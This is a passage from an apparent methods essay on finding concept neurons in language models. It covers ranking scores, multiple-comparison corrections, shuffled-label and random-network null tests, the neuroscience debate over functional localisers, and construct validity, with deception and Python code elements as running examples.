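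Finally, the experimenter can train a probe on all neurons together and use its weights as scores. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is positive as σ(b + Σ w_j a_j), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ |w_j| + λ₂ Σ w_j²,

and the score of neuron j is |w_j|. This rewards what a neuron adds to the others, so the score depends on which other neurons are in the probe. It also depends on scale, because a neuron with activations twice as large needs only half the weight. Experimenters can avoid this by standardising the activations first.

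If two neurons always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the probe's prediction. The L1 penalty is the same however that sum is split between them, so training may put all of it on either neuron. The L2 penalty is smallest when the sum is split equally, which can move both neurons down the ranking.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained L1 probes on Gemma 3 4B to distinguish questions the model always answered correctly from those it always got wrong. The probes picked 10, 8 and 4 neurons on three sets of questions, and 19 of these 22 neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with other units. When the researchers switched to L2 and took lists of the same length, the lists included only 1, 2 and 0 of the original neurons. The eight neurons for biomedical questions predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.97, but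 other neurons could evidently have predicted them about as well.

### Three invented neurons

This example has four positive texts, four negative texts, and three neurons, each with one pooled activation per text. To compute the entropy, we treat the two sets of texts as two languages and count a neuron as active on a text if its activation is above zero.

| Neuron | Positive texts | Negative texts | Difference in means | Welch's t | Average precision | Entropy |
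|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.66 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| B | 40, 10, 35, 15 | 30, 5, 25, 20 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0 |

The difference in means ranks B first, although B has both high and low activations in each set. Welch's t ranks A first, because A's difference of 1.0 is large relative to its spread within each set. Average precision also ranks A first, since every positive text gets a higher activation from A than any negative one. Sorted from B's highest activation to its lowest, the texts are positive, positive, negative, negative, negative, positive, positive, negative. The share of positives among the texts up to and including each positive is 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.57, so B's average precision is 0.77. A probe would need only A, since a threshold of 1.5 on A's activation classifies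 all eight texts correctly.

Scoring by entropy singles out C, the only neuron active in just one of the sets. It does not distinguish A from B, because both are always active. C could respond to something very specific, perhaps one kind of lie, or it could have fired once by accident. Tang and colleagues' threshold would exclude it in either case, because it is active on only a quarter of the positive texts.

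### Neurons with very large activations

B's eight activations run from 5 to 40 in steps of 5. In 62 of the 70 ways to divide the texts into two sets of four, B's mean activations differ by at least 2.5. A's means never differ by more than 1.0, and C's always differ by 1.5. B would therefore come first in a Probeless ranking for nearly any concept, because its activations are large and variable.

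Real models have units like this. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports abnormally large values in many models, including in the activations of MLP neurons. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds residual-stream dimensions that take extreme values on all sorts of inputs and, in five of the eight models it covers, help to predict frequent words. Such a dimension could easily respond to a contrast between plain and elaborate prose, even if the experimenter meant to vary something else. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), which uses Probeless, notes that the method singles out units with large contributions.

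This effect makes the lists of neurons for different concepts share many members. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) looked for neurons behind stereotyped associations in BERT-type models. The lists of the most active neurons for different associations shared 23 to 37 neurons. Lists made by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, shared about 0.3. The comparison makes attribution look better than it should, because its lists contained only one or two neurons each and so could not overlap much.

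One remedy is to remove from the lists any neuron that ranks high for every task. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) did this with seven tasks, dropping neurons in the top 0.5% for all of them. This makes the lists more specific, but it also discards neurons that actually contribute to every task.

Another remedy is to divide each neuron's difference by that neuron's ordinary spread, as Wilam does. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends a similar correction for comparing word representations, where a few dimensions otherwise dominate. If A ordinarily varies by 0.5 and B by 12, A's difference becomes 2.0 and B's becomes 0.4, so A now ranks above B. Unlike the scatter in Welch's t, the ordinary spread does not shrink when the experimenter writes very uniform texts.

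Dividing by the spread can inflate the scores of neurons like C. If C is almost always silent and its ordinary spread is 0.1, its score becomes 15. Wilam therefore sets a minimum for the spread, but this hardly affected the results. How finely Wilam grouped the positions at which the spread is measured mattered more. Using fewer than the original 20 kinds of position gave lists that shared only 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals (medians for different groupings). Even with the finest grouping, the neurons on the list for the "for" loop were concentrated among those that appear on many other lists. Large activations are thus only one reason why a neuron appears repeatedly, and some neurons presumably respond to many things.

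### How far the scores agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared several scores on more than 100 features in seven models. For each score, they trained a classifier on the top-scoring neuron alone and measured the classifier's F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. F1 was 0.832 for both the difference in means and a score related to the t-test, 0.818 for L1 weights, and 0.573 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, L1 weights did slightly better (0.906 against 0.890) but took about 27 times as long to compute.

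This may understate how much the choice of score matters. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means, so the other scores were never applied to a neuron like A if enough neurons like B ranked above it. The scores may also have selected different neurons despite reaching similar accuracy.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the lists of top units that different methods produced for parts of speech, using the residual-stream dimensions of BERT. Probeless shared up to 66% of its top units with a probe that combined L1 and L2 penalties and 55% with an L1 probe, but an L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. Fan and colleagues consider Probeless the most reliable because it agrees most with the other methods. This is weak evidence, since methods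 can agree because they have the same bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result. For language neurons, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* concludes that most models have some language-specific structure, but that which language stands out, and how clearly, depends on how importance is measured.

### A good probe with a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and reporting the accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that a probe on 30 random units reached 81% accuracy on parts of speech, and one on the 30 units Probeless ranked highest reached 92%. With 100 units, the random set reached 92% and the Probeless set 96%. Random units do well because information about parts of speech is spread across many units and the probe learns to combine whichever ones it is given.

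Antverg and Belinkov identified a more basic flaw, the first of two pitfalls in their paper: accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking. They studied 156 configurations, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender, and one of three layers of multilingual BERT. The units were the 768 dimensions of each layer's output. They used three rankings:

- Linear ranks units by the weights of a linear probe.
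- Gaussian assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds one unit at a time, always the one that most improves its own probe.
- Probeless uses the differences in means.

They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst units came first, and added a random ranking. They then tested all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, and measured accuracy as the number of units grew.

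In almost half the configurations, the proper rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the others, the probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed units than the linear probe was with its own best units. In other configurations, the Gaussian probe failed early, and the linear probe, using random or reversed units, beat it. Someone who compared each method only with its own probe would have mistaken the probe's effect for the ranking's. The Gaussian probe's successes came partly from memorising which words had which label.

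Using the same probe for every ranking makes the comparison fairer. Each probe usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse, so all three rankings contain some information. For small numbers of units, the linear probe even did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. These results don't show whether the model itself uses the units, which is the second pitfall.

### Where to cut the list

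Most studies keep a fixed number or percentage of neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the top 1% and repeated the main analyses with 0.5% and 5%. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and Wilam keeps the top 5%, or 7,373 neurons. A fixed score threshold, such as Suau and colleagues' average precision of 0.95, can select no neurons, whereas a fixed percentage always selects some. But among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some may pass the threshold by chance, so using one requires correcting for the number of comparisons.

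*FearCaut-Qwen* ranks neurons with a Borda count, which adds up each neuron's places in several rankings, and keeps the neurons with the lowest totals. Among the three invented neurons, the places by difference, t and average precision add up to 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so A ranks first. For each emotion, the paper then tests lists of 32 to 512 neurons on separate validation data and keeps the length that best predicts the emotion. This gave 256 neurons for fear, 128 for happiness and 256 for sadness. These lengths reflect how many neurons a classifier can use, which may differ from how many the model uses to represent the emotion.

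LAPE requires a cutoff for entropy and another for how often a neuron must be active. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on these cutoffs. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tried entropy cutoffs from 1% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The longer lists of neurons from looser cutoffs worked better for making the model answer in a chosen language, so the stricter cutoff had left out neurons that mattered. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) replaced both cutoffs when they applied the score to the components of sparse autoencoders, which are active much less often than neurons.

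The cutoff also limits what can be learned from the list. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* takes the top 5% within each module of the network, so every module contributes the same share and the list can't be used to find which modules grammar units are concentrated in. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses three cutoffs: the top 1,000 neurons to show which layers they are in, the top 10% to measure how much the lists for different traits overlap, and the top 30% to change the model's answers. It reports little overlap in the top 10%, but the lists used to change the answers may overlap more.

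## Checking that the neurons are not a product of chance

A ranking of 147,456 neurons, the number in the model that Wilam studied, will contain some impressive scores even if the two sets of texts differ in nothing but their labels. Suppose the experimenter tests each neuron separately and accepts every neuron with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real one, so luck alone passes 5% of the neurons, or about 7,373. (Wilam's lists happen to have the same length, but only because Wilam keeps the top 5% whatever their scores.)

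Even a neuron that separates the two sets of texts perfectly may do so by chance. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten positive texts out of twenty. If the labels have nothing to do with a neuron's activations, all of these are equally likely, and only one puts the ten highest activations in the positive set. Among 147,456 neurons, we should therefore expect about 0.8 to separate the sets perfectly by chance. If the neurons were independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one would be 55%. At least one search for theory-of-mind units has used ten texts against ten. With five against five, the expected number of such neurons rises to about 585, and with twenty against twenty it falls to about one millionth.

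### Correcting for the number of tests

Brain imaging has the same problem, since a scan consists of some 130,000 small cubes, or voxels, and researchers test each one. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion the people were feeling. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column appeared to respond to the photographs. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at very lenient thresholds. They also found that 193 of 260 imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made such a correction.

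The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 147,456 neurons, 0.05 becomes 0.00000034, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. This holds whether or not the neurons are independent, but when many of them respond alike, the correction is stricter than it needs to be and misses some real effects. In a test that uses only the order of the activations, ten texts against ten can never meet this threshold, because even perfect separation has a p-value of 1 in 184,756, which is 16 times too high. With groups of equal size, each group needs at least thirteen texts.

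A gentler option is to control the false discovery rate, the share of false positives to expect among the neurons that pass. In the usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, the experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last place i at which

p_i ≤ q × i / m,

where m is the number of tests and q the share of false positives the experimenter will tolerate. All neurons up to that place pass. If 1,000 neurons pass with q = 0.05, the threshold for the last of them is 0.00034, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and about 50 of the 1,000 may be there by luck. That is tolerable for a list that the experimenter means to test further. For a claim about one particular neuron, Bonferroni is safer.

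When effects are strong, correcting for multiple tests removes few of them. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tests, for each of 72 labels, whether changing the activations of the chosen neurons pushes the model's output towards the label more than changing random neurons does. About four labels would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper found 43 before correction and 42 after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

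Neither method helps if the texts are not independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* mistakenly counted related observations as independent, and that another 36% were doubtful. Tokens from the same text are related, and so are passages from the same book.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, looked for neurons of literary style by comparing Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, 27,122 differed at p < 0.05, compared with about 1,638 expected by chance. But Enkhbayar had cut the story's 14,000 words into 156 overlapping chunks totalling about 80,000 tokens, so most passages must have entered the test several times. If every passage counts four times, Welch's t doubles, and about a third of all neurons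 pass a 5% test even when there is no real difference. The larger problem is that all the literary chunks come from one story. The test can show that this story differs from this imitation, but it provides little evidence about literary style in general. The paper also gives two figures for its largest effect (1.4 and 3.12), so its numbers deserve little weight.

### Selecting and testing on different texts

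A top-ranked neuron's score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose that no neuron is related to the label, and that the experimenter compares two sets of ten texts and selects the top 1% of neurons. If the activations are normally distributed, the selected neurons will differ between the two sets by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, which most researchers would call a very large effect. On new texts, the average difference will be zero.

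Reporting the first figure as a finding is called circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* illustrates it with biological neurons. Researchers see no overall effect of a treatment, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active, and the active ones less so. This can happen without any treatment, because extreme first readings are partly due to chance and second readings tend to be closer to the average.

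Bennett and colleagues distinguish double dipping from the problem of multiple comparisons. Correcting for the number of tests limits how many false neurons get onto the list, but the scores of the listed neurons, including the real ones, are still exaggerated because the same texts were used to select and score them. To remove this exaggeration, the experimenter has to score the selected neurons again on texts that were not used to select them. Those texts also can't have been used for any other choice the experimenter made by looking at the results, such as the layer or the length of the list.

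One design tests every unit twice. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) looks for voxels that respond consistently to the same concepts in different formats. It divides the materials for each concept into two halves and counts a voxel only if it passes a 5% test on both. A unit would pass both tests by chance one time in 400, compared with one in 20 for a single test, but in a model with 147,456 neurons that would still leave about 369 false positives. How the materials are divided also matters, because if both halves contain chapters of the same novel, a neuron that responds to the hero's name will pass both tests.

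### Shuffled labels, split sets and fresh draws

A null test repeats the analysis where no real effect can exist. The most common one shuffles the labels. The experimenter pools the texts, assigns them at random to a "positive" and a "negative" set of the original sizes, and scores every neuron again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1).

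With 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The experimenter can use the same shuffles to correct for testing many neurons, by recording the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle. A neuron whose real score exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant at the 5% level for the model as a whole. This method is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction because the shuffles preserve the correlations between neurons.

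Shuffling labels only works if passages from the same source move together. Suppose the deceptive texts come from five novels and the honest ones from five others. Shuffling individual passages spreads every novel over both sets, so the null scores come out low and nearly any real contrast beats them. Shuffling whole novels instead makes the null scores include the differences found between any two groups of five novels. There are only 252 such divisions, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.004 however many passages there are. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise moves all the labels of a token sequence together. On one task, telling odd from even, its probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 with shuffled labels, where guessing gives 0.5, and at least 0.9997 with the real ones.

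Shuffling the labels rules out the possibility that a neuron scored well only because of which texts happened to be in each set. It can't expose a confound, because it breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the concept. If the deceptive texts are all longer than the others, a neuron that responds to length will score higher with the real labels than with any shuffled ones.

Another null test splits the positive set in half and contrasts the two halves. Both halves have the concept, so any difference between them comes from ordinary variation among the texts. The resulting scores give a rough idea of how large a score must be to count as evidence of a concept neuron. This test can be stricter or more lenient than shuffling the labels, depending on how varied the texts are within each set and how many are in each half.

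The experimenter can also draw new texts in the same way as the old ones and check whether the same neurons rank highest. By chance, two random lists of k neurons out of N share k²/N on average, so two lists of 100 out of 768 share about 13. Antverg and Belinkov found that their lists for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, made with the differences in means, shared 70, which seems far more than chance would produce. Lists for unrelated properties would be a better comparison than random lists, because neurons with large and variable activations tend to rank high whatever the concept, so even those lists might share many more than 13.

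### Control tasks

A probe trained on many neurons can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a null test for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nobody would expect ELMo to have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

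A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on the real tags is less informative, because it did nearly as well on tags that mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, which is different from the selectivity score of a single neuron.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has the same tag every time in a control task. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a network with random weights. So control accuracy depends on how easily words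 can be recognised from the activations, as well as on the probe, and a model that preserves word identity well will make any probe look less selective.

The idea also applies to other things that a probe might detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate internal states that succeed at a task from ones that fail. Some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control measures how well by giving all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes it random which states are labelled as successes. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they must pick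 up something besides position. To control for topic in a contrast, an experimenter could similarly shuffle the deceptive and honest labels only among texts on the same topic.

### Networks with random weights

The null tests so far keep the model and change the texts or labels. Another test keeps the texts and labels and replaces the model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights. Anything the analysis finds in this copy can't be a result of training.

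*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment on BERT with entirely random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averages the activations over each sentence, and tests whether the main directions in which these averages vary correlate with the review's sentiment. Several directions in various layers do, at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately does not correct for multiple comparisons, and the correlations are probably too weak to remain significant if it did.

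A statistical correction doesn't help with the other half of the demonstration, in which a probe trained on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than guessing. This is probably because a random network still responds to each word consistently. "Awful" produces much the same numbers whenever it occurs, and the probe can learn that those numbers go with bad reviews. The probe's success is therefore not due to chance, but the information it uses comes from the text.

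To separate what the model learned from what was already in its input, the paper trains the same probes on 100 random networks and applies the p-value formula above, with random networks in place of shuffles. It does this for three properties:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
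- For the latitude and longitude of places, the test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised everything except the word embeddings (the vectors with which the model represents its input tokens). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

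The sentiment result shows that the accuracy of those probes was poor evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence may have hidden part of what it had learned. What such a comparison measures also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Randomising everything measures the total contribution of training, while keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography test, measures only what the layers add to them.

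Hewitt and Liang had found a similar result. Their linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's own word representations, and with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training, but the probe's selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer, so more of its accuracy on the untrained network came from recognising individual words.

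Labels that look convincing can come from random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each autoencoder component from the texts that activated it, and used the description to predict where else the component was active. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input with noise that had no consistent link to the words, the descriptions worked at close to chance level, which suggests the random networks were passing on structure from the text.

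The components in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. The same caution applies to neurons. If only the deceptive texts in a contrast contain the word "lie", an untrained network could easily have a few "deception neurons" whose top texts fit the label very well.

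### A profile that passes

Wilam ran both null tests on labels and sets for 31 elements of Python. It measured the overall size of each element's profile in a middle layer, which combines the scores of all the neurons there. With shuffled labels, the real profile was a median of 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the null profiles, and at least 7.2 times for every element. When the null profiles came from contrasting two halves of one set, the median ratio was 12.8 and the minimum was 6.0.

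These margins are so wide that having only 20 null runs for each element hardly matters. The test shows that the neurons in that layer, taken together, respond to the difference between the sets far more than chance would explain. It doesn't establish this for each of the 7,373 neurons on an element's list, and some of them may well be there by chance.

The repeated draws give a better idea of how many. In the trained model, redrawing the prompts barely changed the profiles (median cosine similarity 0.99), and the lists from the two draws shared about 84% of their neurons at the first saved checkpoint, where two random lists would share 5%. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because both draws kept the same eight basic shapes, and new shapes would presumably have replaced more of the neurons. Wilam's own check supports this. Correcting agreement for the noise between draws gave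 values above 1, which are impossible, for about 150 of the 188 elements.

With random weights, the same prompts gave a similarity of about 0.71, and the lists shared 28% of their neurons. Training therefore accounts for much of the agreement. But 28% is more than five times the overlap expected by chance, so even untrained neurons respond somewhat consistently to the differences between the two sets. Both sets contain the same keyword, so the relevant differences are probably in the surrounding code.

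Probes on the same data show why it is worth running more than one null test. A probe on the untrained network's MLP neurons told the two sets apart with a median accuracy of 80%, while probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. An experimenter who ran only the shuffled-label test could rule out luck, but would be wrong to conclude from the 80% that the model had learned anything. On the residual stream, accuracy was 65% for the untrained network and more than 99% for the trained model.

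Wilam's results thus establish that training produced a repeatable difference, for example between the loops and the same word elsewhere. That difference could still come from a confound, since a consistent confound is as repeatable as a concept. Devbunova's probe for test prompts would almost certainly have beaten shuffled labels, and it would have done well on new samples from the same benchmarks and chats, because the two differ in layout.

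## What would make the category the model's own

Null tests can show that a neuron reliably responds more to one set of texts than to another, but not that "deception" is the right name for what it responds to. Researchers disagree about what would make a name right. Some treat the name as only a summary of the contrast. Others ask that the model represent deception in a sense philosophers would accept, or that the name predict what the model will do. Some doubt that human words fit a model's categories at all.

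### The label as shorthand

If "deception neuron" only means "neuron that scored high on this contrast", the label is correct as long as the score is. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defend the names of brain regions partly on these grounds. The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to objects, and its name saves researchers from spelling out the contrast every time. It can have a name despite its vague edges, just as Mount Fuji does. They consider a name "a tool, not a conclusion", and think it should prompt research into what the region does.

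But people apply the label to texts outside the contrast. Someone who reports that a model's deception neuron was active while the model advised a customer wants the reader to infer something about the advice. If the name only summarises scores on two other sets of texts, it gives the reader no basis for that inference. This view of the name is consistent, but it is hard to keep to it and still do anything useful with the neuron.

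### The dispute over localisers

Saxe and colleagues were replying to *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others attacked the practice of finding a brain region with one fixed contrast. The critique's main objection is that a localiser includes only some of the conditions of a larger experiment. A factorial design combines every value of one property with every value of another. For example, lies and honest statements, each in novels and in letters, make four kinds of text. The table gives the activations of three invented neurons on each kind.

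| Text | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Neuron R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in a novel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest statement in a novel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie in a letter | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest statement in a letter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron P responds to novels, Q to lies, and R to lies only when they occur in novels. A contrast between lies in novels and honest letters gives all three the same score. If the experimenter takes both sets from novels, P scores zero, but Q and R still score the same. To distinguish Q from R, the experimenter needs lies in letters, which activate only Q. R shows what statisticians call an interaction, because lying changes its activation by 1 in novels and by 0 in letters.

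Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, apply this to the face area. A standard localiser compares faces with objects during one task, so it can't show whether the region would prefer faces as strongly during another. They also complain that the name draws attention away from the rest of the brain. Faces also activate regions in the occipital and superior temporal cortex, yet non-experts typically say that the brain processes faces in the face area.

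Saxe and colleagues reply that using a localiser doesn't commit anyone to the label. They give the example of the parahippocampal place area, which responds more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The many objects in a furnished room could have explained that response, so a second experiment showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture without the room. The area responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout of the space was enough to explain the response. Localisers also reliably pick out certain frontal and parietal regions, but these turned out to respond in a wide range of tasks, and the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as units with a function of their own.

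The two sides also disagree about efficiency. Testing a few chosen regions requires a milder correction for multiple tests than testing the whole brain. Saxe and colleagues also point out that every condition added to a factorial design takes scanning time from the conditions that matter. Friston and Henson answer that anyone can restrict a whole-brain analysis to the same few regions.

Localisers are still in use, although Friston and Henson expected them to disappear. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a faster version of the language localiser that shows each word for a fifth of a second. *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* found surprisingly little agreement within the same person when localising regions sensitive to words and to objects, but it recommends collecting more data rather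 than giving up the method.

For language models, Friston's side has the better case. An extra condition takes only a little computing time, and the experimenter can record every neuron at once, so there is little reason to leave rows of the table empty. But the number of rows grows quickly. Ten properties with two values each make 1,024 kinds of text, so the experimenter still has to decide which alternatives to the label are worth testing.

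### From activity back to function

A contrast starts from a property and measures the neuron's response. Using the neuron as a lie detector requires inferring the property from the response. Russell Poldrack discussed this step, known as reverse inference, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Activity in a brain region is good evidence for a mental function only if the region is seldom active when that function isn't engaged. Most brain systems serve more than one function, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts reverse inference among the central problems of brain imaging.

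Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones. If the two sets are the same size, 90% of the texts that activate it are deceptive. If only one text in a hundred is deceptive, as might be the case in ordinary use, the figure is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083,

or about 8%. Even that may be too high, since the 10% comes from whatever honest texts the experimenter happened to choose.

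A more radical worry is that researchers may be looking for the wrong function. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki, in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), objects that his colleagues take terms from psychology and search the brain for their counterparts, although the brain may divide its work differently. Colour may be an example. According to *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, the brain has no single colour region, and a classic localiser for colour areas is not specific to colour processing. Other categories have lasted better. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* targets regions for faces, scenes, bodies, written words, language and other people's beliefs with one set of scans, and tests their selectivity on scans not used to select them. Researchers probably have to judge such categories one at a time.

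Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether a distinction from brain research also holds inside language models. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including its grammar, and functional competence means using language for things like reasoning and recalling facts. They took five tasks of each kind and looked in five models for each task's circuit, the smallest part of the model that can perform the task alone. If the models had one mechanism for formal language, the circuits for formal tasks should have shared many components, but they shared few. However, these circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests that they do have something in common. Whether "formal" is a category inside these models therefore depends on whether one measures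 shared components or performance on other tasks, and both measures are reasonable.

### Agreement between measures

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty, because they have no perfect measure of anxiety against which to check a questionnaire meant to measure it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that such a test gets its support from a network of predictions about how anxiety relates to other things, and called this construct validity. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations. A measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different traits (discriminant validity).

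For neurons, the traits could be deception and fiction, and the methods could be hand-written sentences and a sample of real texts. Each of the four combinations gives every neuron a score. Suppose the two sets of deception scores correlate at only 0.3, while the deception and fiction scores from the hand-written sentences correlate at 0.7. Even if all four contrasts had passed their null tests, the scores would reflect the style of the sentences, or something deception and fiction have in common, more than they reflect deception.

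Saxe and colleagues describe a brain region that meets both demands. Of three neighbouring regions that respond strongly to photographs of bodies, only the right extrastriate body area responds more to body parts seen as another person would see them than to the same parts seen as their owner would. This difference from its neighbours is discriminant evidence. The convergent evidence is that laboratories in Wales and the United States found the same preference with different pictures and scanners. Such agreement counts for less if all the methods share a confound.

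### Representing and misrepresenting a concept

A measure can have excellent construct validity even if the model never uses what the neuron carries. Philosophers of cognitive science usually ask for more before they will say that a system represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three of their conditions into tests. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all three:

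- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

The test for information is a probe. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be smaller than this remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe guarantees a minimum of information. If half the texts are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.4 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.6.

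To test whether the model uses information about deception, the experimenter changes the activations so that every plausible probe for deception becomes less certain, while barely changing the answers of probes for other properties. If the model then performs its task worse, it was using the information. Leaving other properties intact is hard with a single neuron. Setting a polysemantic neuron to zero removes all the information it carried, so the drop in performance may have nothing to do with deception. Harding expects researchers to relax this requirement in practice, and the more they relax it, the less a drop in performance shows about deception in particular.

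Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter shifts the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the explanation was right.

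Neuron P responds to novels, even to honest statements in them. That response is a mistake if P represents deception, but correct if P represents fiction. Harding's test would lower P's activation on such a text and check whether the output improves, but the result depends on the task. The model would do better if it had to pick out lies, but might do worse if it had to predict the next word, because novels have a vocabulary of their own. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about vision. We can call a response to a face-like object a mistake only if we assume that faces are what matters, or assume something about the format in which the rest of the system can use the information.

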